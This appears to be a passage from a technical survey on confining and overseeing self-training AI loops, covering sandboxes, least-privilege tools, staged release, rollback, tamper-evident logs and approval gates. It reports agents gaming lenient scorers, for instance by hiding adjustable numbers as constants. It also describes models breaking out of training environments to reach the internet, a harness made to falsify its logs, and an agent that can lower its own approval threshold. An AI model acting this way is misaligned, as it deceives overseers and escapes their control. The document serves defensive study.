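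The same applies to services that seem harmless. After July, OpenAI cut most of its training environment's outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had its own models attack the environment, and in almost every one of those services they found flaws that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This is strong evidence for including such services in the assessment, at least for a developer whose models are good at hacking. A credential store needs the most care, because whoever controls it can use every permission it holds.

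Shared services can also connect runs that are meant to be separate. DeepSeek's agents build training environments on the same infrastructure that later trains and tests models, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) notes the importance of preventing leaks between the two stages. If an agent that builds an environment leaves a solution on the disk, a model later trained or tested there can score well by finding it. *LEGO-RL* hides a code repository's history while the agent works, since the history may contain the correct fix.

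Another approach is to remove the need for a connection. *LEGO-RL* packages the software that its tests need into each task's image. OpenAI went much further in October 2026, as described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI's models now browse an "offline world" of stored web pages. Some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, so the environment is not completely closed.

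### A complete design: the Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent for a single operator with a laptop and a cloud account. It works on problems whose answers a program or data can check, such as finding a smaller circuit. The agent can propose changes to its own prompts, tools, skills and memory, but the model's weights stay fixed. Everything it may edit is in a "genome", which includes anything it could legitimately want to change. A protected core, which Ganesan calls the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the budget and the rules for accepting edits, so that the agent cannot change its own grade.

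For each attempt, the core starts a fresh container with the network off and a read-only system disk. It mounts the genome, the public part of the task and an earlier solution so that the agent can see them, but never its own code, the hidden data, the scorers or any credentials. The agent works for up to about an hour and leaves a solution in a folder. The core then scores it in a separate sandbox. The core also keeps its own record of the agent's tool calls and does not rely on what the agent reports it ran.

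Agents see only a public score. If a task has hidden data, a private score decides the result. Some tasks have an exact checker and no hidden data. For those, the same program produces both scores, so keeping the private one secret adds little.

The core also checks an agent's spending before each call to the model and ends the run once spending reaches a cap, normally $4. Ganesan added the cap after one run cost $7.15 and brought a session's total to $13.88, over its $10 budget.

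An edit to the genome goes through more checks. The core rejects it if it touches a file outside the genome, changes a protected file at all or alters more than 12 files. The edited version then attempts three ordinary programming tasks and two held-out ones. The core accepts it only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the incumbent's. If a score rises by more than 0.3, a person must review the edit. This precaution is sensible because a sudden jump often means that an agent has found a flaw in the test.

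So far these checks have been applied to one edit. It scored 0.944 on the ordinary tasks, against 0.927 for the incumbent, and both versions scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The core rejected the edit because it cost 2.02 times as much as the incumbent. The hold on large gains could not have been triggered, because if 1 is the top score, the incumbent's scores were too high to rise by 0.3. An organisation that copies this hold needs harder tests or a lower threshold.

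The isolation kept agents away from the scorers but did not fix lenient scoring, which agents exploited four times, usually within one round. In one task, agents had to build a neural network with as few adjustable numbers as possible. Without crossing any boundary, one agent reported a network with only one adjustable number after writing four others into the program as constants. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the trick in their own reports, so Ganesan recommends reading such reports. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape or to read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for one.

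A later mode lets an agent write the scorer for a new task. Automatic checks replace human approval of the scorer. The core runs it on cases with known answers, and a second agent tries to fool it. In one of three runs, a scorer passed these checks even though it would have given better solutions lower scores. The checks had tested whether the scorer accepted the right solutions, but not whether it ranked them in the right order.

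Other designs also protect the final score. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let an agent rewrite even its own procedure for self-improvement, but the agent could not change how candidates were evaluated or, in the main experiments, selected. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) allows a system to revise its internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final assessment or the records it is based on.

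### Least-privilege tool access

A well-confined agent can still do harm with the tools it is given. Google's *Controls*, a list of recommended safeguards for AI systems, treats least privilege (granting only the permissions a job requires) as the upper limit on an agent's permissions and advises adapting them to each request. For example, a support agent that is allowed to issue refunds would not have that permission while answering a question about opening hours.

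To apply this, an organisation first gives every agent, and every run of it, a separate identity. If a hundred runs share one account, an operator cannot tell from the log which run deleted a file, and cannot cut off one run without stopping the rest. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package mirror until July 2026, when OpenAI removed it from new workloads.

Each run then receives credentials for its present task. A credential states who holds it, what the holder may do, with which data and until when, and the issuer signs it so that any alteration can be detected. Short-lived credentials are especially useful in a self-training loop, because a model may copy a credential into its output and that output may become training data. If the credential expired an hour after it was issued, a later version of the model cannot use it. A credential can still be misused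 before it expires, so it is better still to hide it from the model and have a separate program attach it to approved requests.

A new agent should get read access first and write access later, with a narrower scope. Mistakes in reading are usually easier to undo, although in a self-training loop anything the model reads may end up in its weights. Reading before writing is also useful within a single action. Before Sandman's file editor writes to a file, it reads the whole file and checks its fingerprint (a short code computed from the contents), even if the model has seen only part of the file.

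A gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, enforces these grants. It checks the requested tool, the target and, where a limit applies, the amount against what the run may do, then forwards or refuses the call. The gateway works only if the agent cannot edit it and has no other route to the tools, so tool permissions depend on the network rules.

Agents that write their own tools need one more rule, which Wei and colleagues state as the principle that creating a capability must not confer authority. If an agent writes a program that issues refunds, the program should have no more power over refunds than the agent had before. Wei and colleagues list two open problems: checking the combined effects of permitted actions, and withdrawing permissions when the software they depend on changes.

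### An example: a customer-support model

Suppose an online shop fine-tunes the model that answers its customers. Each night the incumbent, acting as the proposer, writes practice conversations and several answers to each. A scorer marks the answers, and a trainer uses the marks to produce a candidate update. The scorer then tests the candidate on held-out conversations, and a release service puts it to work if it passes and a person approves. One reasonable division of permissions would be:

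| Component | May read | May write | May call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Help pages and past conversations without personal details | Practice conversations and answers, in tonight's folder | The incumbent model; an imitation order system with invented customers |
| Trainer | Tonight's marked answers and the incumbent's weights | One new checkpoint, without overwriting old ones | Nothing outside the training cluster |
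| Scorer | Tonight's answers, the shop's policies, the held-out conversations and the candidate | Marks for the trainer; test results in a place that the proposer and trainer cannot read | The candidate, in a fresh sandbox with no network |
| Release service | Test results, the candidate's fingerprint and the approval | The setting that decides which version serves customers | The deployment system, for that candidate only |

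Tonight's proposer might receive a credential that lasts two hours and covers one folder. If the model tries to issue a real refund of €40, the gateway blocks it for lack of permission and logs the attempt. If a bug in the trainer's code makes it request the held-out conversations, the storage service denies the request. The release service checks that the candidate's fingerprint matches the one in the test results before releasing it, so that only the checkpoint that was tested can be released.

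The combination problem arises even here. The proposer is allowed to read past conversations and to write practice ones. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they could let a customer's address pass into the training data and then into the weights, and the live model might later repeat it to someone else. A gateway that checks one call at a time would allow every step, so the shop has to remove personal details from past conversations before the proposer reads them.

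The new version also should not inherit the old one's permission to issue real refunds. It could start with permission only to look up orders, and the organisation could decide separately, later on, whether to let it pay out money.

### What confinement costs

One drawback of confinement is delay. In Amazon's tests, the network rules raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. Over 3.1 million sandboxes, that would add about 1,300 hours of waiting, although thousands of them start in parallel. Virtual machines would be safer, but Yan and colleagues point out that running them on Amazon's cloud requires either whole physical servers or support for running one virtual machine inside another.

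Confinement can also distort what the model learns. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference solutions, which should all pass their tests, under different conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, in 11 cases when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Training a model on such verdicts would penalise correct work. Amazon's system now checks before training that each task's reference solution passes and that an empty answer fails.

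Tight limits also waste work. The evaluation of one valid solution crashed because Ganesan's scoring sandbox had only 2 GB of memory. Four other runs ended without a valid solution when they reached a cloud spending limit.

Confinement takes considerable engineering effort at a large developer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and in August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment. Models that train offline also get no practice on live websites, and a stored copy of a page cannot fully imitate a site that changes or responds. OpenAI nevertheless considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation.

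A small organisation can do a lot with much less money. One person built the Infinity Machine, and its most useful protections come from leaving things out of a container. The best first steps are probably to turn off the network, keep credentials and hidden tests out of the sandbox, and run the scoring in a separate sandbox. Virtual machines become more important as the model gets better at finding flaws in software.

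### Checking the sandbox that is actually running

A running system may differ from its design. When Yan and colleagues tested six containers labelled as having no egress, all six could reach the internet. The label did nothing by itself, because only a modified version of the software installed the blocking rules. The service now applies the label only if it also installs the rules, and a small program in each grading sandbox tests the network access, memory limit and other settings before grading starts.

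Such a test catches mistakes in the set-up but does not measure how well the sandbox would hold against a model trying to escape. Measuring that takes a deliberate attack. OpenAI now does this by having teams of its strongest models continuously try to get out of its training environment. As with any other test in a self-training loop, the organisation has to repeat the attack for each new version, with that version as the attacker.

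## Engineering designs for staged release and rollback

Confinement protects an organisation while a loop is producing a candidate update. To benefit from the candidate, the organisation eventually has to let it do real work, and staged release does this in steps small enough to reverse. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) extends this practice from ordinary software to self-improving agents. A pipeline outside the agent produces one release candidate at a time and keeps a single line of versions, so the organisation always has a known version to return to.

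### The path from candidate to wider use

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) gives an update four possible states: frozen candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. Lonkar has tested only the statistical part of this design, in a simulation without a real agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* puts simulation, sandbox tests and a shadow run before the canary stage. The table combines the two paths and adds a stage of internal work.

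| Stage | Entry test | Exposure | Who or what promotes it | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen candidate | Training or editing has finished and the update's record is complete | None | An automatic check of the record | Any later change, which creates a new candidate |
| Offline capability and safety tests | The candidate's fingerprint matches the record | Test cases and imitation tools in a sandbox | A rule set in advance; also a person if the change is high-risk | A safety failure, a lost ability or too small a gain |
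| Shadow run | A pass on every offline test | Real inputs, but no output takes effect | A reviewer who reads the cases where candidate and incumbent differ | An attempted forbidden action, a privacy leak or worse answers |
| Internal low-stakes work | A clean shadow run | Staff, on tasks they can check and undo | The manager who owns the workflow | More corrections by staff than the incumbent needed |
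| Canary release | Acceptable internal results and a rehearsed rollback | A few per cent of customer requests, with limited tools and spending | A named release owner, using criteria set in advance | A breached limit, or a decision by the person on duty |
| Wider use | A full canary period without a breach | Growing shares, up to all requests | The release owner, at each increase | A drift alarm, an incident or a pattern of complaints |

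Freezing means saving the candidate so that nothing can alter it. Lonkar also keeps the candidate frozen during the canary release, so the version in use is still the one that passed the tests. A self-training loop can continue on a separate copy, but any model it produces is a new candidate and starts at the first stage.

The frozen package should include the software that runs the model. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) ran the same 7-billion-parameter model on 500 prompts in several set-ups. At the low precision common in live services, two mathematically equivalent ways of doing one calculation produced different top-ranked next tokens (words or parts of words) on 8% of prompts. These differences were concentrated where the model was nearly undecided. A model nearly undecided between answering and refusing could therefore pass a safety test in the laboratory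 and behave differently in service.

The offline tests have to show that the candidate is better at something and has not become worse at anything important. Lonkar requires a minimum gain over the incumbent on at least one main goal. There are also mandatory checks, such as limits on tool permissions, and no test score can make up for failing one. For abilities that must not decline, Lonkar compares the candidate with a fixed older version, called the reference. If each version only had to come within one point of its predecessor, ten updates could lose ten points without failing a test. When the team eventually replaces the reference, the new one must itself pass a "bridge test" against the old one. The largest permitted loss since the original reference is then

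ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ,

where ε is the loss allowed against the current reference and each ρ is the loss allowed at one replacement. Losses can still add up, but only by amounts that someone approved.

An average score can hide serious losses, because a candidate that fixes 20 test cases and breaks 15 others still scores higher overall. Zhang's gate therefore gives most weight to individual cases that change from pass to fail. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) sets a separate pass mark for each kind of risk. Its example, a coding assistant, must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, format every structured output correctly and produce no security violations. Such percentages mean little without enough test cases, and deciding how many are enough is a statistical question.

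A test can also be inconclusive. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate with three possible verdicts: promote, hold and roll back. Lonkar likewise logs "failed" and "not shown to be better" separately. The current version stays in use in both cases, but only after a failure does the team know that there is something to fix.

During a shadow run the incumbent still does the actual work, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this passive testing. The run shows how the candidate handles requests that no test writer thought of, and the surprising ones can become new test cases. It is less informative about long tasks, because customers reply to what the incumbent said and the candidate never has to deal with the consequences of its own answers. For the same reason, an agent whose tool calls are all blocked cannot show what it would do with the results.

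A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to a new version, which shows the consequences of live use on a small scale. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions on 1–5% of traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours, with immediate rollback if users become less satisfied or outputs break set rules more often. Two days are enough to notice a broken format but probably not a wrong answer about a warranty, which a customer may discover months later. Besides the share of traffic, Lonkar would let a team limit the users, tools, data, number of tool calls, running time or budget. A summarising agent could go live on a small share of requests, but an agent that can change records may need a shadow run or a person's approval of each action.

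Before the canary release starts, the team has to decide what will stop it and who may stop it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also calls for setting stopping criteria in advance.

Going through every stage takes days or weeks, but a loop may produce a candidate every night. Lonkar proposes assigning each change to a risk tier before testing it. A wording change might need only a short canary release, while one affecting payments or access to sensitive data would need stricter tests and human approval. An organisation could also test every nightly candidate offline and send only the best one each month through the later stages.

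### Why staff come before customers, and where that fails

Published release paths rarely have a separate internal stage, though Lonkar's option of limiting a canary to chosen users would provide one. At this stage, an employee who asks a new support model to draft a reply can spot mistakes, correct them before a customer reads the reply and report them to the people who trained the model. The tasks need to be low-stakes as well as internal. Drafting replies and sorting requests qualify, but running the payroll does not, because a mistake there is hard to undo even though no customer is involved.

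Staff are a poor sample of customers, however. They know the products' names, describe problems in the help pages' wording and rarely try to get refunds they are not owed. They may also have wider permissions. A candidate that relies on internal notes will do well with staff, then either fail with customers or quote the notes to them. Wei and colleagues describe a similar risk within companies, where a workaround that suits one team spreads to teams with different permissions or data.

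A self-training loop can make this worse. If the loop trains on the internal conversations, the next candidate will suit staff even better but may suit customers no better. Success at this stage is therefore good evidence that the candidate is not badly broken, but does little to show that it is ready for the public. It should not be a reason to make the canary release larger or shorter.

### The record each update carries

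Promotion and rollback both depend on knowing what a version is and where it came from. The online shop that retrains its support model each night might keep this record for version 8:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Data provenance | 4,000 practice conversations written by version 7; 600 replayed from version 6's training data; help pages as of 2 March |
| Parent version | Version 7, with fingerprints of its weights, prompts and serving software |
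| Intended scope | Questions about orders and returns, in English; may look up orders but not issue refunds |
| Test results | Scores of versions 7 and 8 on every test, the version of each test, and each case that changed from pass to fail |
| Approver | A named person, the time, and the evidence that person saw |
| Rollback path | Version 7's full package, where it is stored, and the date of the last rehearsal |

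The scope entry stops an update from expanding an agent's powers unnoticed. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes reviews that compare an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies between versions. If version 8 would add a tool that version 7 lacked, the reviewer sees that change separately, regardless of the test scores.

The approver should be a person because someone has to answer for the result. *AURA* (2026), a system that proposes improvements to recommendation software, assigns a named human owner to every change that ships, and engineers may dismiss its proposals.

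The parent version can be hard to establish when a company rents its model. Chishti and colleagues note that providers change hosted models without changing the version name. They cite a 2025 post-mortem by Anthropic on routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to one model while the interface stayed the same. The company can record the model's name, the time and its answers to a fixed set of prompts. These records may reveal a change, but they don't allow the company to restore the old model.

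Once a canary release begins, Lonkar would add its start and end times, its amount of traffic, the alerts, the reason for any rollback and any steps taken to repair harm.

### Pioneer Agent: a gate that sent the system back to version 1

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates most of the work between finding a fault and proposing a new version. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 retrains small models that each do one job, such as sorting customer requests. One model prepares the training data and a different one learns from it, so this is not a complete self-training loop, but such a loop could use the same gate.

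The agent starts from a log of the deployed model's answers, which a program, another model or a person has marked right or wrong. It groups the wrong answers by cause and tests new inputs on the deployed model to confirm each weakness. It builds a training set from corrected failures and near misses, which are inputs that look similar to the failures but need a different answer. If the model has been fine-tuned before, the agent also replays 10–20% of the previous version's training data, because a network trained only on new material tends to lose old abilities.

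Training always restarts from the original base model, so each version depends on its own dataset and settings rather than on earlier updates. Rolling back means restoring the earlier dataset. Restarting is practical here because training takes between 2 and 30 minutes, but it would cost far too much for a large general-purpose model.

By default, a candidate must score at least 96% on the past failures and give no more than two wrong answers on a sample that the old model got right. The same limit of two then applies to the previous checkpoint's test set. These checks still allow performance to fall from one round to the next, although Atreja and colleagues say they prevent it. Each update may break two old answers, and because the check goes back only one checkpoint, small losses can build up. Lonkar's fixed reference addresses this build-up.

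In one trial, a model had to sort 2,999 requests from a public benchmark into 30 categories. The original model sorted 84.9% correctly and got 453 wrong. Version 1, trained on 1,254 examples, corrected 450 of the 453 failures (99.3%) and got one of 198 previously correct requests wrong. One of the three remaining failures had a wrong label in the benchmark, so training could not fix it. The agent added 17 examples aimed at the other two and retrained. Version 2 scored 98.5%, about four fewer correct answers than version 1, so the agent went back to version 1. The run took an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

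Version 2 was still well above the 96% mark. It failed because a separate rule requires the agent to return to the earlier data and settings after any fall in the score. That rule is cautious and takes little work to apply, although a difference of four answers could be due to chance. This was also an easy case because version 2 had not gone into service, so the agent only had to reject a candidate, which is much simpler than recovering from a bad release.

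The 84.9% score covers all 2,999 requests and the 99.3% score covers only the 453 failures, so the difference between them does not measure improvement. The training data also included corrected versions of failed requests, so a high score on those failures may partly reflect memorisation. The 198 older requests are a better test of whether the model lost abilities, but the sample is small.

A more serious weakness is that the agent may lower the 96% threshold if it decides that the remaining failures cannot be fixed. This saves money when labels are wrong, but it also gives the agent power over the approval of updates it proposes.

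Atreja and colleagues also simulated deployments in which a growing share of the logged examples, up to 40%, would teach the model something wrong. On mathematics problems, the score of a model retrained on all the examples fell from 71.6% to 64.7%, while the score of Pioneer Agent's model rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. Pioneer Agent also filtered out bad examples, so the comparison does not show how much the gate and the rollback rule contributed.

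### SoftModel: test data the system may never study

*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) separates training from testing more strictly. It describes a kilobyte-scale neural network that keeps learning while in use. All learning happens in a working copy, while a committed version serves users. The working copy replaces the committed version only if it scores strictly higher on recent labelled examples that the system is never allowed to train on. If a self-study session tries to train on them, the software blocks and logs the attempt.

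Under this rule, Pioneer Agent could use a past failure for training or for the gate, but not for both. It would have had to set aside some of the 453 failures and learn from the rest. The model would have fewer examples to learn from, but its score would say more about new requests.

It is easy to test an update on its own training data by mistake. In an earlier round of experiments, Xie trained trial updates on the same batch used to judge them. Xie then repeated the runs with separate data, and no verdict changed. Even a separate test set gradually becomes less useful as the system bases many decisions on it, because the selected versions start to fit its peculiarities.

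Requiring a strictly higher score can also block a useful update. When conditions change, the outdated model and the adapted one may score the same on a test set that mixes old and new examples, and a tie keeps the outdated model in place. Xie lets the operator judge the models on only the most recent examples. This solves the problem, but whoever chooses how many examples count as recent can then influence the result.

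### Champion and challenger: four possible actions

Pioneer Agent starts from the assumption that the deployed model needs repair. A champion-challenger system first decides whether to change anything. The champion is the incumbent, and challengers train in the background and must beat it. In *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models*, Lim, Lee and Bang (2026) used this pattern for a model that forecasts temperatures, pressures and flows in a laboratory version of a nuclear reactor's cooling system. They fed it recorded data as if the data were arriving live. After each stretch of data, the system takes one of four actions:

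- **Hold** keeps the champion as it is.
- **Alarm** records a warning and changes nothing.
- **Fine-tune** makes a small, limited update after at least four stretches in a row with an average error of 5 or more.
- **Retrain** starts new challengers after two stretches in a row with an error of 8 or more, or after eight weaker warnings together with evidence of drift.

The system must wait four stretches after a fine-tune, six after a retrain and twelve after a failed fine-tune before it tries another change. Without this wait, it could react to an error that its last update had already fixed. A challenger is promoted only if it lowers the average error by at least 0.02 and does no worse on several other measures, including the size of the largest errors. Five language-model agents diagnose problems and recommend actions, but fixed rules determine the final decision.

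The frozen original model had an average error of 7.06. Fixed rules alone reduced this to 6.54. Adding frequent advice from the agents and regular background training reduced it to 5.72, with 13 promotions over six runs. The evidence that the full system beat the frozen model is fairly good for so small a test, but the ranking of the adaptive versions is much less certain.

The rollback rule is the weakest part of the tested design. It applies when the champion produces something that is not a number or when too many forecasts fall outside set physical limits. Lim and colleagues also designed a trigger for persistent large errors but switched it off for these tests. A champion whose forecasts were plausible but badly wrong would have stayed in use until a challenger beat it. An organisation that copies the design should keep that trigger on.

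### What a rollback has to restore

Restoring the old weights is often not enough to undo an update. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's state into its model, its memory, its tools and skills, and its workflow. An update can change any of these, as well as prompts and permissions. Suppose the shop finds a fault in version 8 and reloads version 7's weights but leaves everything else alone. Version 7 would then run with prompts written for version 8, a combination nobody has tested. If the update to version 8 had also changed the format of the order system's results, version 7 might misread them.

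Memory is harder to roll back. If version 8 wrongly saved a note that customers can return opened goods, version 7 will read it after the rollback and repeat the mistake. Loading last week's memory removes that note, but also every correct note saved since. Lonkar suggests either restoring a saved copy or designing each change to memory so that the team can reverse it separately. The second option takes more work in advance but loses fewer correct notes.

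A rollback should restore everything as it was except permissions. Version 7's old settings may include access that the shop has since withdrawn, so the restored version should get only the permissions that both its old settings and the current policy allow.

Lonkar's recovery package also contains the tool versions, the settings that direct traffic and any steps needed to convert stored data. A team should rehearse the rollback before the canary release, when a missing file is much easier to deal with than during an incident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* requires tested rollback and monitoring before full deployment.

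### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring software does not undo what it has already done. The shop can reload version 7 in minutes, but the refunds that version 8 paid and the emails it sent remain. Some effects can be partly remedied, for example with a corrected invoice or an apology, but others cannot, such as Wei and colleagues' examples of an injury caused by a robot and a patient's missed chance of treatment. For irreversible actions, approval beforehand is more useful than a fast rollback. Lonkar wants teams to identify these actions before a candidate can take them and to control them more strictly.

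The bad version can also still affect data and later models after a rollback. Suppose version 8 goes live on Monday and the shop discovers on Thursday that it gives wrong advice about returns. By then it has written three nights of practice conversations, and the loop has trained versions 9, 10 and 11 on them. Restoring version 7 corrects the advice that customers receive, but the next training run would still use those conversations. Version 11 may have passed its tests if they contain no question about returns.

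The update records let the shop carry out the wider recovery that Gong and colleagues call for. The shop can trace what descends from version 8, quarantine it and retrain from version 7 on what is left. Wei and colleagues also propose finding other teams that have adopted the faulty material and withdrawing it there.

The designs above help with only part of this problem. SoftModel keeps a rejected candidate's data out of later versions, but if a bad version passed the gate, its data would carry over. Pioneer Agent restarts from the base model, which removes the old weights' influence, but its replay step could copy bad examples from one dataset to the next. In both systems, someone would still have to find and delete the bad examples.

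There is little evidence on how well such repairs work. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found few in which researchers repaired the descendants of a bad update or tested a system again after it had resumed learning. Repair also takes more work with every round that passes before anyone notices the fault, so there is good reason to pause or slow the loop while a canary is running.

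## Engineering designs for logging, human approval and shutdown

An organisation can trace the descendants of a bad update only if its records are intact. Records in an ordinary log file may not be, because any program or person with write access can change old entries. The risk is greater in a self-training loop because the logging code may be part of the harness that the loop is editing.

### Chaining and signing the entries

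A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. Anyone can recompute the code, and changing one character of the data gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to find other data with the same code. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls from outside the machine they run on, computes the hash of entry *n* as

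*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *x*ₙ),

where *x*ₙ is the entry's content. The online shop's record of releasing version 8 might look like this, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10: trainer saved version 8 | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | 02:45: scorer found 3 unsafe answers in 500 | 7a1c | e09b |
| 3 | 09:05: release owner approved version 8 | e09b | 52fd |

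If someone later changes "3 unsafe answers" to "0", entry 2 no longer hashes to e09b. A forger could replace the stored hash too, but entry 3 still lists e09b as its previous hash. Correcting entry 3 changes its own hash, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry, and the last hash in the chain can no longer be 52fd.

A program with write access to the whole log could do all this rewriting in seconds, and the new chain would be consistent. The shop therefore needs a separate service that signs each new hash with a private key that the agent and the trainer cannot read. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The service also sends a copy of the entry and its signed hash to storage that allows new files but no changes to old ones. An auditor who finds 52fd in that storage and a different hash at the end of the working log knows that someone has altered the log. *aiAuthZ*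 states that only such an outside copy can reveal a complete rewrite.

The copy also reveals when entries are missing from the end. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still form a valid chain. The documentation for Revoco, an open-source tool for undoing agents' actions, also describes this weakness.

A permanent log can conflict with a duty to delete customers' data. *aiAuthZ* deals with this by hashing a fingerprint of the content instead of the content. The shop could then erase an old conversation and still verify the chain around it.

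### Proving that one entry is in a large log

Checking an old entry against the latest signed hash in a plain hash chain means recomputing every hash in between, which is slow if a loop logs a million actions. A Merkle tree shortens this check. The logging system hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. It signs the root, and that signature covers every entry in the tree.

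In a log of four entries, a proof that entry 3 is included needs two other hashes. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, combines that with the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and checks that the final hash equals the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

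*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies Merkle hash trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It also defines a consistency proof, which shows that a later version of the log contains every entry in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

Laurie and colleagues leave one attack unsolved, in which a dishonest log operator shows different people different versions of the log. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* recommends that operators share their roots widely and that users keep copies. A company could send each day's root to its auditor. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, because Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* reported more than 1,750 events a second in 2009. In their design, the logger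 must prove that it has behaved correctly, and they stress the importance of auditing it.

### What a valid signature does not prove

According to NIST's standard for digital signatures, a signature gives assurance that data is unchanged and came from the key holder. The signed statement can still be false. If the shop's scorer overlooked an unsafe answer, the log would contain a wrong number with a valid signature.

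*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested this by giving a coding harness a hash chain over its own record and then making it falsify that record. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness tested exactly as released, omitted tool calls from its saved records in 19 of 28 runs because it recorded neither the model replies it rejected nor the rejections.

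Reading the records more closely helps only a little. The best of the three AI models that examined them noticed about half of the alterations. Having a separate component write a second record worked better. The sandbox kept its own log of the messages between harness and model, and comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers made these alterations themselves, one per record, but the result is still good evidence for a measure that requires fairly few resources. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited had a separate component keeping a second record.

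Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures cannot reveal what an agent leaves out of its own log. An agent's log could be identical for two months, even if a person approved every email it sent in the first month and it sent an extra, unapproved email in the second without logging it. Anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict for both months, so nobody can safely confirm from it that a person approved every email. A mail gateway with its own log would show the extra email. The claim is easier to disprove, because one email from the agent is enough if a complete record of approvals has no entry for it.

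At the shop, the gateway in front of the tools and the service that stores the weights should therefore each keep a log, and someone should regularly compare those logs with the agent's own.

### Deciding which actions need a person

Human approval can prevent an action that a log would only record. Joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in May 2026 calls for human sign-off on high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. CyberScoop reported that the guidance leaves the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need sign-off. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, according to TechInformed.

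*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by reversibility. R0 calls change nothing. An R1 call can be undone exactly, which requires a full record of the earlier state, permission to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider having seen or acted on the change. Undoing an R2 call may leave a small difference that the responsible party accepts. R3 and R4 calls are harder to undo, and R4 includes anything disclosed to outsiders, because people who have read a message still know its contents after it is deleted. The default gate requires human approval for R2 and above. It treats unrecognised calls as R4, so calls to a tool that an agent has just invented are also reviewed.

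Designers need to consider an action's cost and its reach, meaning how many people or systems it affects, as well as its reversibility, since a refund of €40 and one of €40,000 are equally hard to recover. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action by reversibility and consequence, and ranks creating sub-agents highest because it multiplies whatever an agent can do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also considers whether an action touches training data, model weights or the verifier. This matters a great deal in a self-training loop, because an edit to the scorer may be a single line that anyone can reverse, but it influences every update until someone does.

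The shop might classify its actions as follows:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | One customer | Very low | Automatic |
| Save a practice conversation | Yes, until training uses it | The next version | Low | Automatic, with a log entry |
| Refund €40 | Only if the customer pays it back | One customer | €40 | Automatic within a daily limit, for versions with permission |
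| Email 20,000 customers | No | All of them | High | A manager approves the exact text and list |
| Release version 8 | The software, but not its effects | All customers | High | The release owner approves |
| Change the scorer | Yes, but not the updates it has already shaped | Every later version | Possibly very high | Someone outside the team that runs the loop approves |

Assigning these classes takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI model's help, only 75 matched the original draft, and 67 of the others were stricter. Undoing an action can also do damage. In tests with files, restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had written since.

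Finer classes may not reduce the number of approval requests, either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, and their gate would have triggered 1,904 requests, against 1,895 for a simple rule based on reading and writing. The gate caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, while the simple rule caught it in 18. All of that gain came from treating web requests as a possible way for data to leak.

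### What the approver sees, and who may not approve

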